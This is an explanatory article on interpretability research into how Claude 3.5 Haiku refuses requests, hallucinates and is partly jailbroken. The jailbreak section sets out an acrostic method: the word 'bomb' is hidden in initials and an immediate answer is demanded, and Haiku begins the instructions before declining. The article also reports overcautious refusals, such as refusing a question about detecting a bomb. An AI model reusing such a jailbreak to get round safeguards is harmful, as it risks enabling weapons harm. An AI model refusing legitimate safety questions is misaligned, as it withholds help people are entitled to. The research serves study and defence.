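The weight w is 0.42, so the edge is 4 × 0.42 = 1.68. If "Texas" were at a later token position, the signal would have to travel through attention. An attention head that copied half of the vector to that position would halve the edge to 0.84.

The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. If "Texas" also receives 0.5 from a feature for US states and −0.2 from an error node, its total is 1.98. If the threshold is 1, the feature is active with a value of 1.98. Without the contribution from "Dallas", the total would be 0.3 and the feature would be off.

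### From a full graph to a readable diagram

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes each graph to the parts with the most influence on the output. To measure influence, they take the absolute value of each edge's weight and scale the weights of each node's inputs to add up to 1. They multiply the weights along each path to the output and add up the results. If a node receives 60% of its input from "Dallas" and supplies half of the output's input, the path from "Dallas" through that node to the output has a strength of 0.3.

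By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence that remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The calculation ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, so a feature that works against the output can also rank as influential.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers label each feature from text examples and group features with similar roles into "supernodes". In one graph, 18L completes an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", and three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers group these three into one supernode because only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym.

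Researchers need to group features partly because individual features are too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. They tried automatic grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *ADAG* (2026) has since automated the whole procedure on questions about state capitals, sorting features into 64 groups and having a language model describe them.

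Manual labels can be wrong. In a study of how the models add two numbers, the team could check each feature against every possible problem, and found that several labels it had based on text examples alone were incorrect. For example, it had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when the feature was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Ameisen and colleagues say such mistakes must be far worse for refusal features, which have dozens of gradations and no complete list of cases to check against.

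### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state and then its capital, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains two paths from Dallas to "Austin". On one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to activate features that make "Austin" more probable. The other path skips the Texas features.

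To test the graph, the team changed features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed about the same, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave completions that were not capitals.

For a stronger test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They took the California features from a graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, activated them on the Dallas prompt, and suppressed the Texas features. Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce this answer, so this is good evidence that Haiku uses the state to find the capital. Swapping in places that were not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention. According to *ADAG*, researchers found very similar circuitry in the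 open model Llama 3.1 8B.

### What an intervention can confirm

Changing a CLT feature is harder than clamping an SAE feature, because the CLT feature writes to several layers. Adding its vector at each layer while the model runs could count the same effect twice, since a change at layer 2, for example, may already have altered layer 3's output. The team instead uses constrained patching, in which they calculate the changed MLP outputs once, up to a chosen layer, and hold them at those values. After that layer the model runs normally, except that the team often keeps the attention patterns fixed.

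This procedure guarantees some of the results. In the invented example, reversing the sign of "Dallas" changes its edge from 1.68 to −1.68, so the total for "Texas" falls from 1.98 to −1.38. If the team holds the MLP outputs fixed up to the point where "Texas" reads the stream, this drop follows from arithmetic, whatever Haiku would otherwise have done. Ameisen and colleagues write that direct effects between features are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is fixed. The informative results are the knock-on effects, such as whether weakening "Texas" also weakens "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's reply.

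Lindsey and colleagues also had some freedom in how they ran the tests. They typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero was often too weak to change the reply, so they pushed them to negative multiples of their original values. They suspect this was necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism. However, they chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

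The interventions confirm the general direction of an effect better than its details. Haiku adds 36 and 59 to get 95. When the team suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. They also made the same change in 18L and in its local replacement model. One layer later, the two models had moved in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences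 grew considerably over further layers, so predictions about a feature's distant effects are less reliable.

### Global weights

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. To see which features are connected in general, researchers can use the CLT alone to calculate what Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight. They add up what the source feature writes before the target feature's layer, then multiply the sum by the direction that the target reads. The virtual weight between "Dallas" and "Texas" is 0.42 on every prompt. It covers only direct connections within one token position, so it leaves out anything that attention carries between positions.

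Many virtual weights are misleading because all the features share one residual stream, which gives almost any two of them some connection, even if they are never active together. In 18L, the team examined the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant share joined features that were never active on the same token. Such connections probably have no effect on what the model does.

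The team therefore adjusts the weights according to how often the features are active together. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) multiplies the virtual weight V by an average taken over many tokens:

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × mean(aₛ aₜ) / mean(aₜ)

Suppose the "Dallas" feature has activations of 4, 0, 2 and 0 on four tokens, and the "Texas" feature has 2, 0, 1 and 0. The mean of their products is (8 + 0 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 2.5, and the mean activation of "Texas" is 0.75. If the virtual weight between them is 0.42, the adjusted weight is 0.42 × 2.5 / 0.75 = 1.4. A feature with a virtual weight of 0.9 that is never active on the same token as "Texas" has an adjusted weight of zero.

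Lindsey and colleagues used TWERA to look for the features that feed into, and follow from, Haiku's features for harmful requests. The adjustment has two drawbacks for this purpose. First, features that are often active together can score highly even when the virtual weight between them is tiny, so the ranking partly reflects which subjects appear together in text. Second, if one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so their score is close to zero however strong the inhibition is. TWERA could therefore miss a feature that prevents refusals of harmless requests.

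### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are selected successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They suspect that the same mechanisms operate on other prompts, but do not claim it. They also warn that the method could easily miss a computation important for safety, so a search that finds nothing wrong is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

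Some of the failures occur because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with three possible answers, and it correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph traced "B" to a feature active just after the letter (B) in the question. It did not explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that step determined where the model directed its attention. The team manually found three features for correct answers, and interventions showed that they were crucial. Attention also affects part of the jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues studied. Tools for open models have begun to address this limitation, and by 2026 Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, offered graphs that trace attention too.

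The graphs also show only active features, but a reply can depend on a feature that was suppressed. To explain why a model did not refuse, a researcher has to know which refusal features could have been active and what suppressed them. There are tens of millions of inactive features, so the team finds candidates by comparing pairs of similar prompts and looking for features active on one but not the other.

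Error nodes can prevent researchers from tracing a refusal to its cause. In one test, the team asked Haiku for an Office macro that searches files for passwords, in a request with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had activated those features. The CLT's training data probably contained little text of this kind. Since jailbreaks often rely on unusual text, the method may work worst on some of the prompts that safety researchers most want to understand.

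### Does the replacement compute in the same way?

A CLT can predict every MLP output accurately while using different steps from the original model. Researchers call this mechanistic unfaithfulness. The shortened Copenhagen chain may be an example. In the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers, but the CLT's graph doesn't show this. If the reinforcement also happens in the original model, the CLT's graph is easier to read but omits part of the model's computation.

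*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a clear example of a transcoder computing an answer differently from the model it was trained to imitate. Olah knew that the model computes the absolute value of each number in its input separately. He trained a transcoder on random inputs, but repeated one input so that it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a feature that activates on this input and produces the whole answer, although the original model processes that input like any other. Using this one feature instead of three reduces the sparsity penalty. Olah, who works at Anthropic, describes the note as very preliminary. If the same thing happens in real models, it is most likely on text that recurs often in training, which could include stock refusals.

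The sparsity penalty can also encourage a CLT to skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, studies a toy model that evaluates a logical formula in several steps. It shows that CLTs can rewrite such a circuit as a sum of single steps and still match the model's behaviour. This may be because the penalty is lower when one early feature writes to several layers than when each layer has its own feature. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features with one such vector each have a total of 4. A graph of a refusal could therefore have fewer stages than the real computation. CLTs do not always remove intermediate steps, though. The Texas step survived in the Dallas graph, and Haiku's own reply after the California swap is evidence for that step.

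Outsiders can't test Haiku's cross-layer transcoder (CLT), but they can apply the method to open models. Anthropic released software for this in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). In August 2025, Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* announced a joint review of the field by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode.

*CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for training CLTs and reports results for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The CLTs explained about 70 to 80% of the variance in what they were trained to reproduce. The graphs had a replacement score of about 0.8, meaning about 80% of the influence from the prompt to the output passed through features rather than error nodes. Completeness, which gives each important node partial credit for the inputs that features explain, was about 0.95. These scores measure how much of a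 graph consists of features, not whether those features follow the original model's steps.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) compares the next-token predictions of replacement and original models on 50 prompts for each stage of a task, at four model sizes. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, the two agreed on 98.7% of tokens. The figure for 18L was 50%, but Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easiest tokens, so the two results are not directly comparable. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* concludes from the high agreement that a poor dictionary was not the reason one kind of circuit was missing from the smallest model. Agreement on outputs cannot fully establish this, since the toy CLTs also matched their model's behaviour while misrepresenting its steps.

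A better check is to trace a mechanism that researchers have already worked out by other means. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for how GPT-2 computes whether one number is greater than another, which a 2023 study had described. Goodfire concluded that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can find interesting structure with limited human guidance. It also saw hints that different kinds of dictionary may break the same mechanism into different parts.

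## How Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request

Lindsey and colleagues chose a request in which no single word is dangerous, so a filter for forbidden words would not catch it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce chloramine, a toxic gas, when mixed. Haiku refused, though it will write an advertisement for either chemical alone. To refuse, it had to connect the combination with a danger that the prompt doesn't mention.

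The request is also unusual because the user may not know that the mixture is poisonous. A warning would be a reasonable reply, and the attribution graph contains features for warning the user as well as for refusing.

### Tracing the word "I"

The team built the graph for "I", because Haiku's usual apology starts with that word and an advertisement normally wouldn't. Haiku has written nothing before that word, so the graph covers only how it processed the user's message and the chat markers around it.

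As Lindsey and colleagues say, "I" is a good stand-in for the initial decision, but a feature can also make that word more likely for reasons of style. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down a refusal direction, a single vector associated with refusing. The direction combined features for tone, such as hedging, official-sounding language, politeness and apology. Only one of these features produced the opening word, "As" or an equivalent, and the direction had its causal effect through that word. Some of Haiku's refusal features could likewise be features for a stock phrase.

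Haiku can also decline to write the advertisement without starting with "I". It did so in two of the team's three ablations.

### From two cleaning products to an apology

The graph starts with features for the important words in the prompt, including "cleaning", "bleach" and "ammonia". Other features respond to the chat format, in which a human has made a request and the assistant is due to reply.

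The word features activate a group of harm-concept features for the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals. These are active on text about bleach and ammonia, and about related household products such as vinegar. This is the step that requires an inference, much as activating the Texas features did in the question about Dallas.

Three groups of features then lead to the reply. Features for a harmful request from a human activate features for the assistant refusing, which activate features for saying "I" in a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues note that the boundaries between the groups are fuzzy. The number of stages therefore depends partly on how the researchers sorted the features. A cross-layer transcoder can also merge steps that the model performs separately.

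The features for warning the user are on a side branch, and both the assistant features and the refusal features inhibit them. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this happens because Haiku was strongly trained to give the standard apology, at the expense of a warning that would otherwise be appropriate. To test that, they would need to compare Haiku with a version from before this training, and they report no such comparison.

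### Removing parts of the graph

The team then changed three groups of features in Haiku itself, setting them to minus two or minus three times their original activation. They call these changes ablations. If a group normally adds 1 unit to a later feature, setting the group to zero takes away 1 unit, and setting it to minus three times its value takes away 4.

For each change they recorded Haiku's reply at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the most probable next token.

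| Features removed | Haiku's reply |
|---|---|
| None | A refusal |
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later in the text |
| Harmful requests | Something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement |
| Human and assistant context | An immediate warning |

Removing the danger features gave the clearest result. Haiku complied, and the groups further along the graph weakened, two to zero and the other two to 35% and 55% of their original activation. Haiku still gave a warning late in its reply because the team had changed the features only on the prompt, so the danger features could become active when Haiku itself wrote "bleach" and "ammonia". The team's method of intervening makes the weakening of some features almost automatic, but not the change in the reply. That change is good evidence that Haiku refused because it had connected the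 two chemicals with a danger.

When the team removed the harmful-request features instead, Haiku no longer refused outright but still addressed the danger. Removing the human and assistant features had the same effect, but more abruptly. One published reply starts "WARNING: DO NOT MIX BLEACH AND AMMONIA!" and then describes burns, lung damage and death. Haiku can therefore represent a mixture as dangerous without refusing. The danger features promote both a refusal and a warning, and Haiku normally refuses.

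The team's activation measurements make the chain look less simple. When the team pushed the harmful-request features well below zero, every other group kept at least 48% of its original activation, so the refusal features must have other inputs. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), which looked for features that cause refusals by ablating them, also found redundancy in refusal mechanisms. When several features can do the same job, the effect of removing one group understates how much it normally contributes. Redundancy might also be one reason why the team had to push features to negative values to change Haiku's reply.

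Lindsey and colleagues attribute the immediate warning in the third ablation to the assistant and refusal features no longer suppressing the warning features. But no group rose above 122% of its original activation, so the warning features gained little. Two other groups fell to 16% and 2%. Haiku may have given the warning mainly because the competing refusal had collapsed. Without the features for a conversation, it may also have continued the text more as a pretrained model would, and most text that mentions mixing bleach with ammonia is probably a warning against it.

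The team does not report the effect of an equally strong change to unrelated features. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) includes such a control for a different model. It measured the log-odds of refusal, which are positive when a refusal is more likely than not. On 64 harmful prompts, ablating the traced circuit lowered the average from 4.9 to −9.7, while ablating three random circuits of matched size left it between 4.55 and 4.70. The Haiku result rests on one prompt, but the three ablations in Haiku changed the reply in different ways that each fit the features' labels, and general damage to the model would be unlikely to do that.

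### The same order across many harms

The team used the adjusted global weights (TWERA) to check whether the same kinds of feature are connected in general. They looked for features that feed into a general harmful-request feature and found ones for particular harms, including assassination, criminals and blackmail. Most of these are active on ordinary text and do not depend on a conversation between a user and an assistant.

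The researchers also found refusal features deeper in the model, downstream of the harmful-request features. The order in the bleach example therefore seems to be general: harm-concept features feed harmful-request features, which feed refusal features. This order also fits the Sonnet experiment, in which a broad harm feature did more to produce "cannot" than any feature for a particular drug.

This account leaves out whatever prevents Claude from refusing harmless questions. A question about who assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand ought to activate the assassination feature, but a useful assistant should answer it. Either the harm-concept feature alone is too weak to activate the harmful-request features, or something else inhibits them. TWERA is badly suited to distinguishing these explanations because it gives reliable inhibition a score near zero.

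### Two hundred prompts from SORRY-Bench

The team also checked the global weights against individual refusals. They built attribution graphs for 200 varied prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse, and ranked the features by their average influence across the graphs. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and these were strongly connected to one another in the global weights.

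Averaging favours general features. Suppose a feature for blackmail has an influence of 0.5 in the five graphs about blackmail and none in the other 195. Its average is 0.0125, so it ranks below a feature with an influence of only 0.02 in every graph, even though the blackmail feature matters far more when the subject is blackmail. The ranking is good for finding features that many refusals share, but it doesn't measure how much any one refusal depends on them. Influence also ignores sign, so a feature that works against refusing could appear on the list.

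Lindsey and colleagues then compared the features' decoder weights, which are the vectors the features write into the residual stream. The features formed several weak clusters by meaning. The team takes this as a sign that refusal is "more complicated than a single linear binary classifier", and notes that the finding agrees with work on open models that describes refusal as a cone of directions.

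A linear binary classifier computes one score from the vector x,

score = w · x + b

and chooses between two outcomes according to whether the score is above zero. If Haiku's refusals worked this way, the only thing that would matter about a refusal feature is how far its output extends along w. The clusters suggest that refusal features write various kinds of information, which a single score would lose.

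Features that write different vectors can still contribute to a single refusal score. Suppose one refusal feature writes (1, 0.8) and another writes (1, −0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.36 / 1.64, or about 0.22, so they would look fairly unrelated. If later layers read only the first number, both features have the same effect on refusal. To rule this out, the team would have to examine what later layers read, or change each cluster separately and compare the replies. They report neither test and give no figures for how distinct the clusters are.

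The clusters could also reflect the wording of the reply. Haiku may need separate features for apologising, for stating a rule and for offering help, even if it makes one decision about whether to refuse. The tone features in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* are consistent with this explanation.

There is some evidence from another model that a single number can account for most of a refusal circuit's effect. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* ablated its refusal circuit, then restored only one coordinate of the layer-15 activations at every prompt token, which recovered 94.2% of the lost log-odds. The paper does not claim that all refusal is one-dimensional, and the recovery is less surprising because the circuit was selected for its effect on that coordinate. Haiku's weak clusters are a reason to doubt that it has a single classifier, but they don't rule one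 out.

### Does fine-tuning connect the harm features?

Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning connects the harm categories from pretraining to a general signal for harmful requests, and they give two reasons. The harm-concept features are mostly active on text like that used in pretraining, while the harmful-request features are typically active in conversations between a human and an assistant. The team also found that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. They describe this as suggestive in the section on refusals, but write more confidently in the introduction that they "find evidence" that the model builds its general harmful-request feature during fine-tuning.

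The result about dictionaries may also be explained by the text they were trained on. Like the Sonnet dictionaries, these had little chance to learn features that are active mainly in conversations, regardless of when Haiku acquired those features. The result may therefore provide little evidence about what Haiku learned at each stage.

But pretraining gives a model features that help it predict pretraining text, so a harmful-request feature produced by pretraining should be active on at least some of that text. A dictionary trained on the same kind of text would then have a chance to find it. The absence of such features is therefore some evidence that pretraining did not produce them. This evidence is weaker if the relevant passages are rare, since the Sonnet study showed that dictionaries often miss rare concepts.

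Such passages exist in some pretraining data. *Base LLMs refuse too* examined open base models, which have not been fine-tuned for chat, and found that they already refused some harmful requests. The researchers had assumed that fine-tuning taught models a new ability, but concluded that it often strengthened existing circuits. In one case, however, the base model refused but refusal directions transferred less well between it and its chat version, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed the mechanism more drastically.

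A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* attributed the base models' refusals to their training data. Pretraining data now includes text produced by chatbots, and developers often filter that data or add synthetic text, some of it written as instructions. Before any fine-tuning, a model could learn from such material how an assistant refuses a harmful request. This could apply to Haiku, which came out in October 2024, when a lot of chatbot text was already in circulation. If so, fine-tuning would have strengthened existing connections between harm and refusal.

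Both accounts predict the connections the team found in the finished model, and global weights don't show when those connections formed. To decide between the accounts, Anthropic could train dictionaries on activations from Haiku before and after fine-tuning, using text that includes harmful requests in both cases. If the hypothesis is right, the earlier model should have the features for assassination and blackmail, but the general harmful-request feature should be missing or only weakly connected to them.

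### When Haiku does not know the answer

Haiku also refuses questions when it lacks the information. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, for example, it apologizes instead of naming one. Lindsey and colleagues traced the "I" at the start of that apology and found two competing paths. Features related to sport raise the probability of naming a sport, but the path leading to the apology has a stronger effect.

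Haiku produces the apology through a group of "can't answer" features. These are active when an assistant questions the premise of a user's question or says that it lacks the information to reply. They receive direct input from features that are active in human-assistant conversations generally. This suggests that the "can't answer" features are on by default and that Haiku has to switch them off to answer.

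The "can't answer" features also receive input from features for unfamiliar names. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate the unfamiliar-name features, so Anthropic's team suspects that these too are on by default whenever a name appears.

For comparison, the team asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and Haiku answered "Basketball". The features for unfamiliar names and for "can't answer" were each at 10% or less of their activation on the Batkin prompt. Features related to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which are active on questions about things the assistant is likely to know. These features and the Jordan features both inhibited "can't answer". Ferrando and colleagues had earlier used sparse autoencoders to find similar features for known and unknown entities, and had shown that they affect a model's assessment of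 whether it can answer. The Haiku graphs add an account of how such features affect one another.

The team tested the circuit by changing each group on both prompts. They group "known answer" and "known entity" together.

| Question about | Features changed | Strength | Most probable start of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | | "I", beginning a refusal (99.7%) |
| Batkin | Known answer | +5× | "Chess" (51%) |
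| Batkin | Can't answer | −10× | "Chess" (39%) |
| Batkin | Unknown name | −20× | "Chess" (88%) |
| Jordan | None | | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | Known answer | −20× | Words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" (91% together) |
| Jordan | Can't answer | +20× | "I", beginning a refusal (54%) |
| Jordan | Unknown name | +20× | "Basketball" (99%) |

On the Batkin prompt, all three changes had the effects expected from the graph. Haiku stopped apologising and named a sport, apparently at random. This is evidence that the path towards naming a sport was already present and that the apology had been overriding it.

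For Jordan, raising the "can't answer" features made a refusal the most likely reply, though "Basketball" still had a probability of 34%. Suppressing the known-answer features made Haiku sound unsure, but it did not apologise.

Raising the unknown-name features on the Jordan prompt did not make Haiku refuse. A simple sum shows why Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to. Suppose the "can't answer" features receive 1 unit by default, 1 more for an unfamiliar name and −3 for a known answer. The total is 2 for Batkin and −2 for Jordan, so the features are on for Batkin and off for Jordan. If the researchers raise the contribution from an unfamiliar name to 20 on the Jordan prompt, the total becomes 18 and Haiku should refuse. In the experiment, Haiku still answered "Basketball" and the "can't answer" features stayed at 8% of their Batkin level. The team could not produce a refusal this way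 before the model broke down. The unknown-name features evidently matter on the Batkin prompt, because suppressing them there removed the refusal, but raising them is not enough to cause a refusal when Haiku recognises the person. The graph does not show why.

Another reason for caution is that the team needed 5 to 20 times a feature's usual activation here, compared with 2 or 3 times in the bleach and ammonia example. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

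These graphs also give only limited support to the claim that Haiku is sceptical of every request by default. General conversation features feed directly into the "can't answer" features, which supports the claim, and such a default would explain why Haiku needs no special detector for unknown names. But the published examples are all short factual questions about people, and the team does not report how active the "can't answer" features are when a user asks for a poem or a translation.

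### A wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy

The same circuit may help explain hallucination, in which a model makes up false information. The team asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a famous paper that he did not write. When the team asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the Haiku study, it apologised and said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

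On the Batson question, the "can't answer" features promoted the apology and none of the known-answer features were active. When the team artificially activated the known-answer features at five times their normal strength, Haiku described Batson as a researcher but still declined to name a paper. At fifteen times, it called him an American author and credited him with "The Batson Principle", a made-up work on ethical business decisions.

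On the Karpathy question, several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than on the Jordan prompt. They inhibited the "can't answer" and unknown-name features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku recognised the name, which suppressed the refusal even though the model lacked the answer. When they pushed the known-answer features further in the negative direction, as far as −10 times, Haiku eventually apologised and asked for more context.

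This fits the idea that Haiku may answer because it recognises a person, even when it doesn't know the particular fact. But Haiku may have known a paper by Karpathy. In one of the printed replies, it gave the wrong title, then corrected itself and named *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, which he did co-write. The known-answer features may therefore have correctly indicated that Haiku had an answer, and the error may have come later, when it retrieved the wrong title. Distinguishing between these explanations would take more than one question. The team could compare how active the known-answer features are for many authors whose papers Haiku can name and many it only recognises.

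### Do the two kinds of refusal share any machinery?

The graphs for bleach and Batkin both end in "I", and in both, features for the conversation between a human and an assistant help produce the refusal. The standard refusal disappeared when the team weakened those features on the bleach prompt, and Haiku guessed a sport when they left out the chat format on the Batkin prompt. In both cases, refusing seems to be part of how Haiku behaves as an assistant.

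In the published graphs, the bleach refusal goes from the conversation features to the "I" through features for harmful requests, while the Batkin refusal goes through "can't answer". Lindsey and colleagues do not say whether the features for saying "I" in a refusal are also active on the Batkin prompt. Haiku plausibly uses the same ones, since both replies begin with the same apology, but shared wording would not make the decisions themselves similar.

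Haiku seems to comply with requests by default and refuse only when it detects a danger, but to refuse factual questions by default and answer only when it detects a familiar subject. Lindsey and colleagues also use the phrase "default refusal" for the request about bleach and ammonia, but there they mean the standard "I apologize" that Haiku gives in place of a warning. Haiku will write an advertisement for bleach alone, so the harm circuit is not active for every request.

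Knowledge also affects the two circuits differently. Haiku refuses the bleach and ammonia request because it knows about those chemicals, while its familiarity with Michael Jordan lets it answer the question about him. If known-answer features are active on the bleach prompt, they do not prevent the refusal, which suggests that they act only on the "can't answer" features. The team could test this by raising the known-answer features on the bleach prompt to the strength that made Haiku invent a sport for Batkin. If Haiku still refused, the two decisions would be largely separate. The team could then suppress the features for saying "I" in a refusal on both prompts to see whether the circuits share their last step.

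## Why a jailbreak partly worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Lindsey and colleagues traced one that partly worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt contained a phrase of four unrelated words whose initials spelled "bomb". It asked Haiku to put the initials together and explain how to make what they spelled, answering immediately without reasoning step by step. Haiku wrote the word, then a sentence that began "To make a bomb" and listed ingredients. It began the next sentence with "However" and declined to give details.

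An attribution graph explains only one output token, so the team built separate graphs for several points in this reply. They wanted to know why Haiku didn't refuse at the start or right after writing the word, and why it refused when it did.

### The direct request

For comparison, the team asked Haiku directly how to make a bomb. It refused from the first word, "I".

In the graph for the word "I", "bomb" activates features for bombs and other weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which then activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. The request features, together with features for a conversation between a human and an assistant, activate a group of features for harmful requests and refusals, which makes the model more likely to output "I".

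Haiku therefore has separate features for the subject of bombs and for making a bomb, and in this graph the refusal goes through the features for making one. The direct request is also the baseline, so a feature at 30% of baseline on the jailbreak is 30% as active as it was on the direct request.

### How Haiku spelled the word

Haiku's first word was correct, but the graph contains no step that combines the letters into the concept of a bomb, so Haiku doesn't appear to have decoded the message and ignored the danger. Instead, features for taking initials and forming acronyms combine with each word of the phrase to activate features that favour a certain letter in a certain place. One group favours words that start with B, another favours words with an O in the middle, and so on. Each group separately raises the probability of outputs that fit its letter.

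A toy calculation shows how this can produce the right word. Suppose each of four groups adds 2 to the score of every candidate that has its letter in the right place:

| Candidate | Letters in the right place | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BOMB | 4 | 8 |
| TOMB | 3 | 6 |
| BOOM | 2 | 4 |

A model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so a lead of 2 makes "BOMB" about 7.4 (e²) times as probable as "TOMB". "BOMB" is about 55 times as probable as "BOOM". The correct word is easily the most probable, although no part of the calculation represents its meaning.

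Haiku's spelling mistakes fit this account. It nearly always got the first three letters right, but about 10% of the time it made a mistake after that, such as adding an extra letter. If it had worked out the whole word before writing it down, it should have made fewer such mistakes. The graph also shows a weakness where these mistakes occur, because one group of features for the letter B did not help produce the output, which surprised the team.

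The graph alone can't establish that Haiku had no concept of a bomb at this stage, because error nodes hide part of the computation. But the team also looked for signs of harm before the reply began, and found that Haiku had at most a faint signal of danger. Harmful-request features are often active on the line breaks between the user's message and the assistant's turn. On the jailbreak, one such feature on the line breaks and another on the "Assistant" marker reached only about 2% of baseline. A less specific feature, often related to refusals, reached 30%. Another, whose strongest examples were about making weapons, was active on "make one", but it also responds to making other things.

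### After the word appeared

Once Haiku had written the word, it was part of the model's input, and features for bombs and explosives became active. Haiku still continued with "To", which had a probability of 87%. According to the graph, features for requesting and giving instructions produced "To". The words "make a bomb" then came mostly from copying and simple grammar, such as a feature for "To" followed by a verb, "a" and a noun. None of these graphs had a strong path towards refusing.

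The graphs leave out inactive features, so they could not show why the refusal was missing. The team instead checked individual features at the position of the word and found two candidates related to harmful requests or refusals, one active at about 30% of baseline and the other at about 10%.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku had not connected the request with its subject. It had features for a user asking how to do something and features for bombs, but the features for making a bomb were not yet active. In the direct request, "make" and "bomb" are close together in the user's question, whereas in the jailbreak the user writes only "make one", and the word "bomb" comes later, in Haiku's own reply.

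The order matters because attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the position of "one" could not receive anything from a word Haiku had not yet written. To connect the two, attention at the new word's position would have had to bring in the request from the user's message, and the team thinks it did not. When Haiku restated the request as "To make a bomb", the verb and the weapon were next to each other, and the missing features became active.

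The team tested this by changing features at the position of the newly written word:

| Change | Probability of starting a refusal with "I" |
|---|---|
| None | Negligible |
| Raise general bomb features, at a range of strengths | At most 6% |
| Raise one "make a bomb" feature to 10 times its later activation | 85% |

The "make a bomb" feature also activated the harmful-request features, as the hypothesis predicted. The comparison with the general features shows that Haiku does not refuse merely because the subject of bombs is strengthened, although strengthening those features did have some effect. In one printed reply, Haiku still began with "To make a bomb" but declined in the same sentence, earlier than it had without the change.

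As with other features raised far above their usual level, this shows the feature can cause a refusal, but not that Haiku complied because the feature was absent. The team does not report suppressing the same feature on the direct request to see whether Haiku then gave instructions.

The refusal also occurred only when the team let the attention patterns change in response to the feature. So part of the route from "make a bomb" to a refusal must go through attention, which the graphs do not trace.

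### A refusal without the "make a bomb" features

In April 2025, a month after the main study, two members of Anthropic's interpretability team described a result that complicates this explanation. Their prompt gave the letters of the word separately instead of hiding them in a phrase. They had expected a result between the direct request and the successful jailbreak, but Haiku refused. The graph contained no features specifically for making a bomb, and the features for the word "bomb" led almost directly to those for harmful requests.

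If the word "make" had little to do with the refusal, replacing it with a harmless verb should not change the reply. The researchers asked Haiku how to detect a bomb instead, and compared the wording:

| How the user wrote "bomb" | Reply to a question about detecting one |
|---|---|
| Normally | Safety advice |
| As initials of the jailbreak phrase | An answer |
| As separate letters | A refusal |

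Haiku's refusal wrongly implied that the user had asked about creating explosives or weapons. Spelling out the word had made the model more likely to refuse, even when the question was about safety.

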